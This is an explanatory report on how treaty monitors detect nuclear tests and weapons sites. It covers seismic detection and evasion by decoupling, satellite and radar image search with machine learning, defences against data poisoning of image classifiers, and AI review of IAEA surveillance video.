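*Detection probabilities from Carmichael and colleagues.*

The explosion result applies when an earthquake occurs within 100 seconds and about 250 km of the explosion, according to the Seismological Society of America's *Could Seismic Signals from Earthquakes Mask the Signals of an Underground Explosion?* (2025). A correlation detector is vulnerable to earthquakes because their waves are much stronger than ordinary noise and partly resemble the template. The result for natural events also affects monitoring because it suggests that earthquake catalogues omit many small events during swarms. An agency that uses such a catalogue to estimate normal activity near a test site will underestimate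 it.

Masking by earthquakes lowers the average chance of detection only slightly, unless the violator can time the explosion. Suppose an area has ten earthquakes a day that could mask an explosion. The 100 seconds before and after each one add up to about 2% of the day, so an explosion at a random time would still have about a 96% chance of detection.

On the other hand, the experiment made detection easier in one respect, because the injected signals were scaled copies of the detector's own template. A real explosion a few kilometres from the template's source would match less well, so the true detection probabilities could be lower both with and without an earthquake.

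The explosion in the study was also far smaller than the secret tests of 1–10 kilotons that the National Research Council's *Dealing with Evasive Underground Nuclear Testing* (2012) mainly considers. Even a one-kiloton test muffled as well as any on record would give a signal equivalent to that of an explosion of about 15 tons, nearly nine times the size of the one in the study. Carmichael and colleagues have shown that masking is possible for very small explosions, but not that it would work for a muffled one-kiloton test.

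According to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Can earthquakes hide underground explosions?* (2025), masking can succeed only if the explosion is small enough that only one array can detect it and no radioactive material leaks out. The Seismological Society of America says a coinciding earthquake is unlikely to hide an explosion completely, because monitors also look for other evidence, such as radionuclides in the air. Carmichael presents the method mainly as a way to calculate a detection probability that monitors can combine with this evidence.

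### Muffled explosions

A state can also weaken the signal itself. If a nuclear device explodes in a large underground cavity, much of its energy compresses the gas there instead of deforming the rock. Seismologists call this decoupling. The largest reduction on record comes from a 0.38-kiloton American test in 1966, which produced seismic waves about 70 times weaker than an ordinary explosion of the same size would have.

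A larger Soviet test in 1976, with a yield of 8–10 kilotons, was much less successful. Its signal was only 12–15 times weaker than normal, and stations as far away as Canada recorded it. Computer models adjusted to fit the American test put the reduction at a factor of 50–65, so a violator relying on them would have expected a signal about four times weaker than the one recorded. The National Research Council considers this uncertainty a serious obstacle for anyone planning a secret test.

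Decoupling also works less well at high frequencies. The Council cites a calculation for a 10-kiloton explosion in which decoupling reduces the signal by a factor of about 70 at low frequencies but only about 15 at 10 cycles per second. Stations at regional distances can often record frequencies up to 20 cycles per second where the rock transmits them well, as it does in North Korea, most of Russia and the areas near the Chinese and Indian test sites. A monitor can therefore recover part of the lost signal with closer stations and detectors that use the high frequencies.

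The Council concluded that monitors would probably detect decoupled tests of 1–10 kilotons. It noted that the network could detect 15 tons at Russia's Arctic test site, and that other stations had recorded chemical explosions of one or two tons from about 300 km away in north-east China. These results come from well-covered areas, whereas the CTBTO's figure of 500 tons is for identification across the whole network.

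Data on decoupled explosions remain scarce. On 30 September 2026 the US National Nuclear Security Administration set off chemical explosives underground to improve the detection of low-yield tests, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear* (2026). Trevithick (2026) reported in *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* that the explosion took place in a tunnel to imitate a decoupled nuclear test.

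### Telling explosions from earthquakes

An explosion pushes rock outwards in every direction and mostly produces compressional waves, called P-waves. An earthquake moves blocks of rock past each other and produces stronger shear waves, called S-waves. The ratio of P-wave to S-wave strength helps to distinguish explosions from earthquakes, but the signal from a small or distant event may be too weak to measure this ratio.

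The data centre automatically screens out events that are clearly natural or non-nuclear. Villagrán, Mialle and Graham give the share of events expected to get each screening result. The last column shows how many events a day each share represents, based on the long-term average of 87.

| Result of screening | Share of events | Events a day |
|---|---|---|
| Screened out as natural or non-nuclear | 32% | 28 |
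| Too small to consider, below magnitude 3.5 | 35% | 30 |
| Insufficient data | 19% | 17 |
| Tested but not screened out | 14% | 12 |

The tests give no result for more than half of the events, including the smallest, where a violator would hope to hide an explosion. An event that is tested but not ruled out is not necessarily suspicious, since the software may lack a strong reason to call it an earthquake. According to the National Academy of Sciences, only one or two events a year needed special study in the late 1990s. They included two mine collapses, a small earthquake near Russia's Arctic test site and the explosions that sank a Russian submarine in 2000.

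Researchers at the Australian National University and Los Alamos, led by Mark Hoggard, developed a more accurate test in 2024. *Seismic moment tensor classification using elliptical distribution functions on the hypersphere* starts from the moment tensor, a set of six numbers that describe how the rock deformed at the source. The method divides these numbers by their overall size, leaving only the pattern of deformation, and treats the result as a point on a six-dimensional sphere. Explosions cluster in one region of the sphere and earthquakes in another. Hoggard and colleagues found that the clusters were elongated, not round, as earlier methods had assumed. They fitted an elliptical distribution to each cluster and used Bayes' rule to calculate which one an event more probably belonged to.

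Researchers tested the method on 140 known explosions and 1,149 earthquakes from the western United States. It recognised 99% of the explosions, compared with 82% before, according to EarthSky's *Underground nuclear tests now 99% detectable* (2024). The two it missed were a nuclear test from 1983 and a chemical explosion from 2018. The method classified 98% of the earthquakes correctly and recognised all six North Korean nuclear tests.

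These figures make the method more useful for dismissing events than for supporting an accusation against a state. Classifying an event as an earthquake makes an explosion about 70 times less likely, which would save analysts much work. An explosion becomes about 50 times more likely when the method classifies the event as one, but explosions are so rare that this is too little to support an accusation. If the method misclassified as explosions 2% of the roughly 32,000 events in the bulletin each year, it would produce more than 600 false alarms annually.

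EarthSky also confuses identification with detection in its headline. The method needs a moment tensor, which seismologists can calculate only for an event they have already detected and recorded well. Suppose an earthquake reduces the detection probability of an explosion to 37%. Raising the identification rate from 82% to 99% would then raise the chance of both detecting and identifying the explosion from 30% to 37%. Also restoring the detection probability to 97% would raise that chance to 96%. In practice, a 1.7-ton explosion recorded by one array would probably not yield a usable moment tensor.

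Other machine learning methods have to cope with limited data on explosions, as Barama (2025) notes in *Limits of explosion discrimination for monitoring efforts with machine learning*. Researchers can add data by setting off chemical explosions. EarthScope's *Nuclear explosion monitoring gets new dataset* describes two weeks of recordings around a 10-ton explosion in Nevada, made with seismometers, sound sensors and magnetometers. The recordings also include mining activity, other explosions and natural tremors, so developers can use them to check for false alarms as well as detections.

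Past nuclear tests can also make later ones harder to identify. Anyone monitoring North Korea's test site now has to look for a small explosion among earthquakes that earlier tests helped to cause. *North Korea's Underground Nuclear Tests Are Reactivating Dormant Earthquake Fault Lines* (Phelan, 2026) reports that researchers in China counted 1,399 earthquakes near the site between 2008 and 2025. The activity kept spreading for years after the last test in September 2017, whereas at older test sites in Nevada and Kazakhstan it usually faded within weeks.

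### A disputed signal from Lop Nur

In February 2026 the United States accused China of conducting a secret nuclear test near its old Lop Nur test site on 22 June 2020 and using decoupling to hide it. China called the accusation groundless. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) reports that US officials later gave the time as 9:18 GMT and the magnitude as about 2.75. Ground motion at that magnitude is about 18 times weaker than at 4.0, below which the bulletin starts to miss events in the region.

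The reviewed bulletin lists only one event in the region that day, an earthquake more than an hour after the stated time. When CTBTO examined the stated time, however, it found two very small events 12 seconds apart, at estimated locations about 60 km from each other. Both were far below 500 tons, and the organisation said it could not determine their cause with confidence from these data alone.

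A search at a known time is a single test, so a threshold of 1.64 standard deviations keeps the false alarm probability at 5%, but a search through a million independent moments would need a threshold of about 5.3 to do the same. The lower threshold is justified only if the United States had a reason independent of the recordings to choose 9:18. If its analysts searched through months of recordings and picked the most suspicious signal, they should apply the higher threshold.

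A US official said that the signal was almost certainly a single explosion. Ben Dando of NORSAR, a Norwegian organisation that monitors nuclear tests, agreed that the ratio of waves was consistent with an explosion. But he told NPR (*U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test*, 2026) that the signal was weak and came from a single station, so a natural event remained possible. NORSAR could neither confirm nor refute the accusation. CSIS's *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur* did not settle the question either.

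Kitov reprocessed three days of the network's data from the region with correlation detectors and found 30 possible events, 12 of them on 22 June. Twenty of the 30 fell within the same nine hours of the day, compared with about 11 expected by chance, so Kitov attributes most of the events to mining and other industry. No analyst has reviewed them, and Kitov does not identify any of them as the alleged test. The result shows how much ordinary activity falls below the bulletin's limit, and any of it could look suspicious to somebody searching for a test.

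Inspectors at the site could look for better evidence, such as gamma rays from the debris of very small tests inside containment vessels. De Troullioud de Lanversin and colleagues trained a machine learning model on 66 million simulated measurements of these gamma rays. The model compared the strength of radiation from fission products with that from plutonium to classify tests as above or below a chosen yield. With the limit set at the equivalent of 1 kg of TNT, it was more than 95% accurate for tests only 100 g above or below. A yield of 1 kg is hundreds of thousands of times smaller than the seismic network's limit, but the method requires access to the vessel and has so far worked only on simulated data. It also measures yield, whereas the treaty as the nuclear powers interpret it forbids any self-sustaining chain reaction, however small.

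The test-ban treaty allows on-site inspections only after it enters into force, and nine of the 44 countries that must ratify it first have not done so.

### The inspection dispute of 1963

When the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated a complete test ban in early 1963, they disagreed over how to handle unidentified seismic events. Seismologists could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so the two sides discussed sending inspectors to the sites of some suspicious events. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) reports that Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year and the United States asked for seven. They also disagreed about how inspections should work. An inspection could reassure one side but also help it spy on the other.

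The value of each inspection depended on how many events seismologists could not explain. If there were 70 such events a year and inspectors chose among them at random, seven inspections would give a 10% chance of visiting the site of a single secret test, and three would give about 4%. If better seismology reduced the unexplained events to 14, the chances would rise to 50% and 21%. Three inspections with the better seismology would therefore be more likely to reach the test site than seven without it.

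But seismology could not determine the right number of inspections. Daley argues that both figures were political judgements about how much uncertainty each government would accept. The negotiators failed to agree on a complete ban, and the treaty they signed later that year prohibited tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space but allowed them underground.

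## Searching satellite images of large areas

A missile silo or a secret enrichment plant produces no signal like the seismic waves from an underground explosion, which can reach stations thousands of kilometres away. Monitors have to find it in satellite images that mostly show farmland, forest and towns. In 2024 commercial high-resolution satellites photographed millions of square kilometres a day, while one analyst could review only about 100, according to Stanford HAI's *Thermal Satellite Imagery for the Detection and Monitoring of Nuclear Weapons* (2024). Software can reduce the area that people have to look at several hundredfold, but it can also discard the area that contains the prohibited site.

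### From images to a short list

A wide-area search usually has six steps:

1. Software divides the area into overlapping tiles a little larger than the object, so that at least one tile contains all of it.
2. A classifier scores every tile and passes on those above a threshold.
3. Software groups neighbouring hits. Because the tiles overlap, a real site normally causes several hits close together, which become one candidate.
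4. Software compares images from different dates and gives priority to places that have changed.
5. A second kind of sensor, such as radar or a thermal camera, examines the remaining candidates.
6. Analysts look at what is left.

The first steps have to use little computation per tile because they run on every tile. Each step can lose a real site, and no later step can recover it. If steps 2 to 5 each keep 95% of the real sites, only about 81% reach the analysts. Step 4 is particularly risky if the prohibited work is in an old building, which may look the same on every date.

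### The Missouri search for missile sites

In *Rapid broad area search and detection of Chinese surface-to-air missile sites* (2017), Marcum, Davis and colleagues at the University of Missouri measured how much software speeds up such a search. They searched about 94,000 km² along the coast of south-east China for anti-aircraft missile bases, which typically have four to six launch pads in a ring. Fourteen bases in the area were already on a public list.

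Marcum and colleagues trained a neural network on 94 sites elsewhere in China and on 376 images of places 5 km from those sites, which taught it to ignore similar landscapes. The network then scored 19.7 million overlapping squares, each 256 m wide. In earlier tests with a 50% confidence threshold, it had a false alarm probability of 0.3%, which would mean about 59,000 false hits in the search area. They therefore raised the threshold to 99% and got 9,278 hits, which clustering reduced to 2,079 candidates.

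Three students with experience of satellite images searched the whole area by eye. Six other people reviewed only the candidates. Both searches found two sites missing from the public list, which brought the total to 16.

| Searchers | Time per person | Sites found, of 16 | False reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three experienced students, by eye | 42–77 hours | 12–15 | 0–2 |
| Four novices, with software | 35–50 minutes | 11–15 | 0–1 |
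| Two experts, with software | 27–59 minutes | 15 | 0 |

*Results from Marcum and colleagues.*

The novices searched the same area as the students in an average of 42 minutes, which was 81 times faster, and found about the same share of the sites. The comparison counts only human time, not the 13 hours of computing it took to score the images.

Fifteen of the 2,079 candidates were real sites, about one in 140. The novices spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each candidate, and one of them rejected four real sites. Nobody who used the software could have found the 16th site, because the clustering program discarded isolated hits as noise. The network had flagged that site with 99.999% confidence, but in only one square.

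The software also skipped about 5,100 km² of mostly rural, thinly populated land for which only blurrier images were available. This land contained no known missile sites, but a state with something to hide might well choose such a place. An agency should therefore report both what its software found and which areas it did not search.

*Broad Area Search and Detection of Surface-to-Air Missile Sites*, a 2020 follow-up by Cannaday, Davis and colleagues, reduced the number of false candidates. They note that even a detector with 99% accuracy would make about 88,000 errors in 10,000 km², because it has to score millions of overlapping squares. A newer network found all 16 sites with 338 false candidates. They then trained separate detectors for parts of a site, such as launch pads, missiles and launch vehicles, and ran them on sharper images of each candidate. Combining the results left 39 false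 candidates and kept all 16 sites. A stricter combination left 11 false candidates but lost one site.

These figures are probably optimistic, because Cannaday and colleagues tried more than 200 combinations and picked the best ones by checking them against the known sites. An agency searching for unknown sites would have to choose a combination in advance.

Anti-aircraft sites are also easier to find than most treaty violations because they follow a standard layout and more than 2,000 examples are known worldwide. Very few secret enrichment plants are known, and they have no standard layout. The students who searched by eye covered about 1,600 km² an hour, far more than Stanford HAI's figure of 100 km², presumably because they were looking for one distinctive pattern rather than anything that looked suspicious.

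### Systems from 2025 and 2026

Some newer systems can recognise a type of facility without any training images of it. In *Aperture*, Mondal, Batra and Mall (2026) use one AI model to list the visible parts of each type, such as the chimneys and coal yard of a coal power plant. A second model, which accepts images as well as text, scores whether each part is present, and the system picks the type with the highest average score. If a technology changes, an expert can edit the list instead of retraining the model.

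Small parts are hard to detect because the model has to shrink a large image before processing it. In one example, an image covering 4 km² was 4,096 pixels wide, and shrinking it left a chimney only 14 pixels in size. Aperture therefore divides the image into quarters, zooms in on the most promising one and repeats. Checking every region at every scale would require 341 views instead of one. Zooming in selectively avoids most of that work, but the system can miss a part if it picks the wrong quarter early on.

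An agency needs graded scores to set a threshold, and asking a model how confident it is does not reliably produce them. When Mondal and colleagues asked a model for its confidence in 35,200 answers, it rated 98.7% of them at 90% or higher. They got more useful scores from the probabilities the model assigned internally to the words "yes" and "no".

A test of Aperture used 800 images of six facility types in the United States, India and China. Aperture's average F1 score (1 is perfect) was more than 0.10 higher than the scores of the best other methods that need no training. But every image contained one of the six types, so the test does not measure how many false alarms Aperture would raise over land without these facilities. Aperture is better suited to identifying candidates that another program has found than to searching large areas itself.

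Anomaly detection can search for objects that nobody has described, but it leaves more for people to review. *Where are the Whales* (2025) used it to flag unusual points on the sea surface. One scene of 1,056 km² produced 220 points, which three experts labelled in a total of 31 minutes. Another of 1,083 km² produced 555 points and took 139 minutes. At these rates, labelling an area the size of the Chinese one would take 43–190 hours. Land would probably take longer because it varies far more than open water.

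Few studies include field visits to check what the software has found. *AI-ming backwards* (2025), an archaeology paper, is an exception. A neural network searched old American spy satellite images of Iraq for ancient settlements, and a field team confirmed four of its eight candidate sites. Eight sites are too few for a precise estimate of accuracy, but field visits measure performance on previously unrecorded sites.

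Some software now runs several steps of the analysis by itself. *China touts AI ‘brain’ to speed up satellite targeting* (Kong, 2026) describes a Chinese system in which an AI model directs a set of image-analysis tools. Its developers say it shortens the analysis and works around obstacles without human help. For verification, the number of real sites such a system wrongly discards during the analysis matters more than its speed.

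### Comparing dates with radar

Ordinary photographs from two dates can differ because of shadows, seasons or cloud. Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) avoids some of these problems because the satellite provides its own illumination with microwave pulses. It records the strength of each echo and its phase, which is the position of the returning wave in its cycle. The phase depends on the distance to the ground. The wavelength is a few centimetres on many radar satellites, and the phase changes when the surface moves by a small fraction of that.

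Coherent change detection compares the echoes from two passes over the same place. For a small group of neighbouring pixels, the software calculates the coherence:

γ = |Σaᵢbᵢ*| / √(Σ|aᵢ|² × Σ|bᵢ|²)

Here aᵢ and bᵢ are the echoes on the two dates, written as complex numbers that contain strength and phase, and the asterisk reverses the phase of bᵢ. The formula has the same form as the correlation seismologists use to match signals. The value of γ is close to 1 if the surface is undisturbed, and it falls if a truck has rearranged the sand, because the phases no longer match.

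Comparing radar images taken at different times can reveal vehicle tracks that are invisible in a photograph, even if no satellite was overhead when the vehicles passed. The Federation of American Scientists reproduces one such comparison, which shows military vehicle tracks in fields near Yelnya, a Russian base, before the 2022 invasion of Ukraine. The IAEA uses the same kind of data to look for undeclared activity at nuclear facilities between other observations.

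A fall in coherence shows that something disturbed the ground but not what it was. Rain, ploughing and wind in the trees can all lower coherence, so the method works best on bare, firm surfaces such as compacted sand. Used alone over a large area, it would raise too many false alarms. It is more useful at a few hundred known places, where the agency has learned how much the coherence normally varies.

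Thermal images can help detect activity that doesn't change how a site looks, such as a reactor running, which gives off heat. Analysts and students in the Stanford project compared thermal images with ordinary ones and concluded that a dormant North Korean reactor was probably operating again.

### Silos and mobile launchers

New missile silos are among the easiest violations to find. *Inspections Without Inspectors*, a Federation of American Scientists report by Igor Morić and Matt Korda, puts an American Minuteman silo at about 24.4 m deep and 7.6 m wide. Digging the hole produces some 1,100 m³ of earth, more than 100 loads for a 10 m³ truck. Spread one metre deep, this earth would cover more than 1,000 pixels in an image with one-metre resolution. Building silos also takes heavy machinery, and states usually build them in groups, far from towns.

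Over two months in 2021, several teams without access to secret images found hundreds of new silos in northern China. Digging under a roof also leaves visible evidence. LaFoy and Eveleth's *Possible ICBM Modernization Underway at Sundian* describes four tall structures that China put up between early 2016 and late 2017, mostly over old missile launch sites. A large pile of earth was growing near each one, which suggested digging underneath.

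Morić and Korda conclude that silo construction is extraordinarily hard to hide. Known cases cannot fully prove this, because they exclude any silos that nobody found. But the size of the missile determines how much earth a state must dig out, and the state can only move or disguise that earth afterward.

Mobile launchers, which are large trucks, leave much less evidence. Russian and Chinese launchers usually stand in shelters when not on patrol. Detecting a vehicle in the open takes an image resolution of about 1.5 m, and identifying its precise type takes about 0.3 m. Neither resolution helps if the vehicle is under a roof or has driven away. Under New START, Russia had an hour to close a base after an inspection was announced, which was often long enough to move launchers out.

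The best place to count mobile launchers is where they are made. States assemble them in a small number of specialised buildings whose locations are widely known, so analysts can use satellite images to monitor the exits. This method counts new launchers but cannot correct an error in the initial count.

### How often to look

Since a launcher is visible only some of the time, the chance of detecting it depends on the number and timing of the images. If it is in the open for a share e of the time, and a monitor takes n images at independent times, then

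chance of escaping every image = (1 − e)ⁿ

A launcher that is exposed 5% of the time has a 95% chance of escaping detection in one image, but only about a 5% chance of escaping detection in all of 60 independent images. This result is very sensitive to the assumptions.

| Conditions | Chance of escaping 60 images |
|---|---|
| Independent times, clear sky, perfect recognition | 5% |
| The classifier recognises an exposed launcher 80% of the time | 9% |
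| Cloud blocks half of the images | 21% |
| Images at one fixed hour, launcher exposed at another fixed time chosen at random | 95% |
| Movements fitted to known satellite passes | 100% |

The case in the fourth row can arise without deception. Many imaging satellites pass over a place at the same local time each day. If a crew always moves its launcher during the same 72 minutes, which is 5% of a day, the satellite photographs the move either every day or never, so 60 images give no better chance of detecting it than one.

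Satellite orbits are predictable, so a state can also deliberately avoid the passes. The monitor needs images at different hours, including radar images at night, from enough satellites that the gaps between images are too short for the prohibited activity. More images at the same hours would not help. Morić and Korda cite a Sandia National Laboratories estimate that loading a large Russian SS-18 missile into its silo takes about 12 hours. A single daily image has a 50% chance of falling during a loading operation that starts at a random time, and no chance if the state times the operation to avoid it. With an image every eight hours, at least one must fall during the operation.

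Driving a launcher from one shelter to another may take only minutes, and no current satellite system covers an area continuously enough to guarantee an image of the move. Comparing radar images from different passes can partly compensate, because the launcher's tracks remain after the drive is over. Having to avoid every satellite pass also limits when a violator can move launchers, especially as the number of satellites grows.

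### Cooperative technical means

Morić and Korda propose an agreement to solve the problem of exposure. Under their "cooperative technical means", which would involve no on-site inspections, the United States and Russia would return to New START's limits, resume data exchanges and notifications, and deliberately show their weapons to each other's satellites.

The inspecting side would choose a silo or submarine and a time window, and the host country would open the hatch. The host could also remove a missile's nose cover so that a satellite could count the re-entry vehicles, the cones that carry warheads. Bombers and mobile launchers would have painted codes readable from above. Radar satellites would monitor air bases in all weather, software would count the aircraft, and sharper cameras would read the codes when the sky was clear. At warhead stores, the host could cover roads with compacted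 sand or lay chains across them to make passing trucks easier to detect by radar.

The codes may be the most useful part, because they let a monitor who suspects that a state has too many launchers look for evidence without counting all of them at once. A single image of a launcher without a code, or of two launchers with the same code on the same day, is evidence of a violation. The state could still keep extra launchers permanently under cover, but it could hardly train with them.

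Remote checks could also be more frequent than visits, because they disturb a base less. Suppose a state has 400 missiles in silos and has put extra warheads on 20 of them. New START allowed up to ten inspections a year at operating bases, and inspectors counted the warheads on one missile each time. Ten random checks would have a 40% chance of including at least one of the 20 missiles, and 60 remote checks would have a 96% chance. This assumes that the state has too little notice to remove the extra warheads before it opens the silo, and that the satellite can count what is inside.

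The second assumption is doubtful for commercial satellites, whose sharpest unprocessed images have a resolution of about 30 cm. Morić and Korda examined such images and found several questions that they could not answer:

- An image of an open silo may not reveal with confidence whether there is a missile inside.
- Five bumps in the open tubes of a submarine could be missiles or covers that keep out water.
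- The fins that distinguish nuclear-capable B-52 bombers from the others are about 30 cm long, the width of a single pixel.

American government satellites can produce images with a resolution of 10 cm or better, as became clear when President Trump published one in 2019. They could probably settle some of these questions. But a state that relied on them for evidence would lose one attraction of the proposal, which is that it could publish commercial images of a violation without revealing what its secret satellites can do.

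No satellite image can show whether a re-entry vehicle contains a nuclear warhead or is a decoy, but counting the re-entry vehicles still gives the maximum number of warheads on the displayed missile. Morić and Korda accept that their system would at first detect violations less reliably than inspections, and that a state could move a few warheads unnoticed. The proposal is therefore strongest for limits on silos, submarines and bombers, and weakest for limits on warheads.

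It also depends on continued cooperation. If a state stops opening its silos, the monitor has only ordinary satellite images, although the refusal is itself a warning. US officials could still rule out large Russian violations about two years after Russia suspended its participation in New START, but this does not show that satellites can detect small violations without cooperation.

### Bans on concealment

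Arms control treaties have protected satellite monitoring since 1972. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks agreement (SALT I) banned interference with the other side's national technical means, and Article X of New START kept the ban in force until that treaty expired. Under SALT II, signed in 1979, the two sides also refrained from concealment that would hinder verification. The US Senate never ratified SALT II, but both countries observed it until 1986 and relied mainly on satellites and other intelligence to check each other.

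Without such a ban, a roof over a construction site may be protection from the weather, an ordinary security measure or an attempt to hide a violation. If a treaty forbids new covers over silos, building the roof is itself a violation, and the monitor does not have to prove what is underneath. Software can also find a large new roof more easily than a missile.

Treaties can go further and require parties to leave items where satellites can see them. New START obliged each side to leave the pieces of a dismantled bomber in the open for at least 60 days. If satellites photograph the site once a day and each image independently has a 50% chance of being blocked by cloud, the chance of getting no clear image in 60 days is negligible. Even if each image had a 90% chance of being blocked, the chance of getting no clear image would be only 0.2%.

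A ban on interference still allows a state to keep some things indoors, such as mobile launchers in their shelters. Morić and Korda therefore want states to have specific duties to show these launchers.

### Deception aimed at the classifier

A state may also try to make the software overlook something that is visible in the image. Jingjie He (2025), in *An Expanding Counter-AI Matrix*, lists four threats to AI systems that analyse satellite images:

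| Threat | What the attacker does | Effect on verification |
|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Corrupts the training data | The model learns to ignore some violations |
| Model evasion | Changes what the trained model receives | The model gives a violation a low score |
| Data inference | Works out what was in the training data | The attacker learns which sites the agency knows |
| Model extraction | Builds a copy of the model | The attacker can study its weaknesses in private |

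In early research on evasion, attacks slightly changed every pixel of an image. RAND, a US research organisation, considers this impractical in the physical world because an adversary is unlikely to be able to inject noise directly into a remote sensor. Large coloured patterns placed on or near an object can also mislead a classifier, but a person looking at the image may notice them. An agency can therefore reduce the threat considerably by protecting image files between the satellite and the classifier, using authentication methods like those for camera recordings.

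A second sensor helps because a pattern designed to deceive a classifier of photographs may not affect radar echoes or heat. How much it helps depends on the rule for combining the sensors. Suppose deception makes an optical classifier miss a plant 90% of the time, while a radar classifier still detects it 80% of the time, and the two are independent. If either alarm is enough, the probability of detection is 82%. If the radar examines only places that the optical classifier has already flagged, the probability is 8%.

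The six-step search uses the second rule, which is efficient against innocent errors but offers almost no protection against evasion. If each classifier has a false alarm probability of 1%, accepting either alarm everywhere would produce about 20,000 false alarms per million tiles instead of 100. A reasonable compromise is to run the radar independently at military bases, industrial sites and other places where a violation is more likely, and to use the second rule elsewhere.

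Using several models can give the same protection if they have different weaknesses. The part detectors at Missouri removed 88% of the false candidates without losing a site, but the test involved no deception, and they too examined only places that the first network had flagged. Models trained on the same images may also share a weakness. If a deception succeeds half the time against each of two models, it defeats both 25% of the time when their failures are independent and 50% of the time when they always fail together. "Trained separately" should therefore mean using different networks and different training images, prepared by different people.

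Training data needs particular protection when examples are scarce. The Missouri team turned each original image into 9,504 training images by rotating, mirroring and shifting it, so one corrupted original would have produced 9,504 corrupted copies. Checking the 94 originals is much easier than checking nearly 900,000 copies. One person on the team verified the location and label of each site, and a more experienced analyst could then correct or reject it. An agency could also keep a protected record of every image and change, and retest the model on separate images that the people who prepare the training data cannot alter. geoLab's *Satellite Data Poisoning Project (SDPP)*, at William & Mary, a US university, is testing attacks on training data and defences against them.

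A detector already in use can be partly protected without retraining. *Defense Against Adversarial Cloud Attack on Remote Sensing Salient Object* (2024) places a second network in front of the detector, meant to remove misleading cloud-like patterns from each image. An agency should also keep the original images, because the network might remove real evidence too.

To prevent data inference and model extraction, an agency has to limit who can use the model and see its scores. This may conflict with member states' wish to examine software that could lead to an accusation against them. One solution is to let them test it under supervision, without letting them keep a copy or see the current threshold.

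Human checks are a strong defence against patterns that mislead only software, provided that people see the image. In the Missouri trial, reviewers rejected all, or all but one, of the roughly 2,060 false candidates, and the two experts accepted every real site they saw. They never saw the one site the software missed, so they could not correct that error. Random checks of low-scoring tiles would rarely find such a site. If one tile in a million contains a hidden plant, a random sample of 1,000 has a 0.1% chance of including it. Random samples are better for showing that a classifier fails often. To catch a single deception, analysts should regularly look at the most sensitive places, whatever score the software gives them.

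People can misjudge what the software understands. *The emerging AI battlespace* (He, 2026) calls for a culture of scepticism and rejects the belief that AI understands the world as humans do. Analysts also need to be sceptical of images from unknown sources. *Google Introduces Deepfake Satellite Imagery* (Federation of American Scientists, July 2026) warns that a new feature makes fake satellite images easy to produce. An agency that buys images directly from the satellite's operator is less exposed to this risk. It can also compare an image's shadows and viewing angle with the satellite's known position. Amateurs used this method to identify the satellite that took Trump's 2019 image.

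## Reviewing camera recordings from nuclear facilities

The IAEA's cameras inside declared plants record activity around cooling ponds, cranes and doors. Inspectors review the recordings later, and may do so as a general check, to look for a particular event, or to follow up an odd reading from another instrument (Cui, Gastelum and colleagues, 2018, *Using Deep Machine Learning to Conduct Object-Based Identification and Motion Detection*).

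Inspectors told Cui and colleagues that transfers of spent fuel are among the most time-consuming events to review. Workers load the fuel from a cooling pond into a cask, a heavy shielded container, then dry the cask and move it to storage. A transfer can take one to two weeks. The cask passes from one camera's view to another's while people, cranes and other containers move around it.

For more than two decades, inspectors used review software that could flag changes of scene, black images and missing scenes. But a flagged change could be a departing cask or just a passing worker. *Next Generation Surveillance Review (NGSR)* (Thomas, Alessandrello et al., 2021) describes a replacement that plays recordings from several cameras in sync, so that an inspector can follow a cask between views. The new software also has better motion detection and lets inspectors examine the technical data stored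 with each image.

### Recognising known objects

Object recognition software draws a box around each object it has learned to recognise and gives the box a confidence score. Training a network from scratch can take tens of thousands of labelled images, and images from nuclear plants are confidential. Engineers therefore start with a network that has already learned to detect edges and shapes in everyday photographs and retrain it on a small number of cask images.

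The IAEA worked with two US laboratories, Brookhaven and Sandia, to test deep learning for reviewing surveillance video. *Deep Learning Techniques To Increase Productivity Of Safeguards Surveillance Review* (Thomas, Passerini and colleagues, 2021) reports that inspectors at some facilities needed several person-days to review one month of video. The team labelled casks in 2,384 images from 23 cameras at five facilities and trained a network on about 1,900 of them. Tested on 475 others, the network reached a mean average precision of 92.9%.

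To calculate average precision, engineers lower the threshold in steps and measure, at each one, what share of the real casks the network finds (recall) and what share of its detections are correct (precision). Average precision is the area under the curve that plots precision against recall. The 92.9% therefore summarises many thresholds and is not the detection probability at any one of them. Cui (2019), in *Safeguards Technology Development Program Annual Report of FY 2018*, notes that users who most want to avoid misses could set the threshold at 0.01 instead of about 0.5 and accept more false detections.

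The 475 test images were selected at random, so most probably came from cameras that had also supplied training images. In Cui's earlier trials, networks performed much worse on images from cameras or locations that were missing from their training data. Sandia trained a network on 264 phone pictures of a white container, all taken outside its test facility. Average precision for the container was 81% on phone pictures but only 18% on surveillance images from inside the facility. In a separate trial at Brookhaven, a network trained without any images from the test site had a mean average precision of about 30%. Adding 25 local images to the training data doubled this, and adding 100–150 brought it close to the 83% achieved by a network trained entirely on local images.

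Errors on single images matter less for casks, which stay in view for a long time. If a network recognises a cask in only half of the images and its errors are independent, the chance of missing the cask in ten images in a row is 0.1%. The errors will not be independent if a crane hides the cask or the cask has an unfamiliar shape. Small, quick movements are harder to detect. A camera that takes one picture every ten minutes has only a 30% chance of photographing an object that a worker carries through its view in three minutes.

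By 2024 the IAEA had developed a system for CANDU plants, which use a Canadian reactor design. *Tracking Spent Fuel Movements with a Modular Deep Learning System* (Thomas, Pollack and colleagues, 2024) describes how the system follows casks from the ponds to dry storage. The cameras send their images to dedicated servers, which run the neural networks automatically. *Deep Learning Systems for Increased Safeguards Surveillance Review Productivity* (Thomas, Alessandrello and colleagues, 2021) had proposed processing images as they arrive, because inspectors would otherwise face a long wait each time they started a review. The system flags events in the review software and can fill in a draft report from a list of predefined activities. In tests it was far more accurate than motion detection.

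But if nuclear material left the plant in a toolbox or a new type of container, a network trained on casks would probably give it a low score, and the list of predefined activities would not include it.

### Learning what is normal

Anomaly detection might flag the toolbox if nothing like it normally left the plant. Smith, Hannasch and colleagues (2021), in *A Deep Learning Method For Spatio-temporal Detection Of Atypical Activity*, used a neural network called PredNet, which predicts the next frame of a video from the frames before it. The software compares the prediction with the actual frame and calculates a score, such as the mean squared error:

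E = (1/N) × Σ(xᵢ − pᵢ)²

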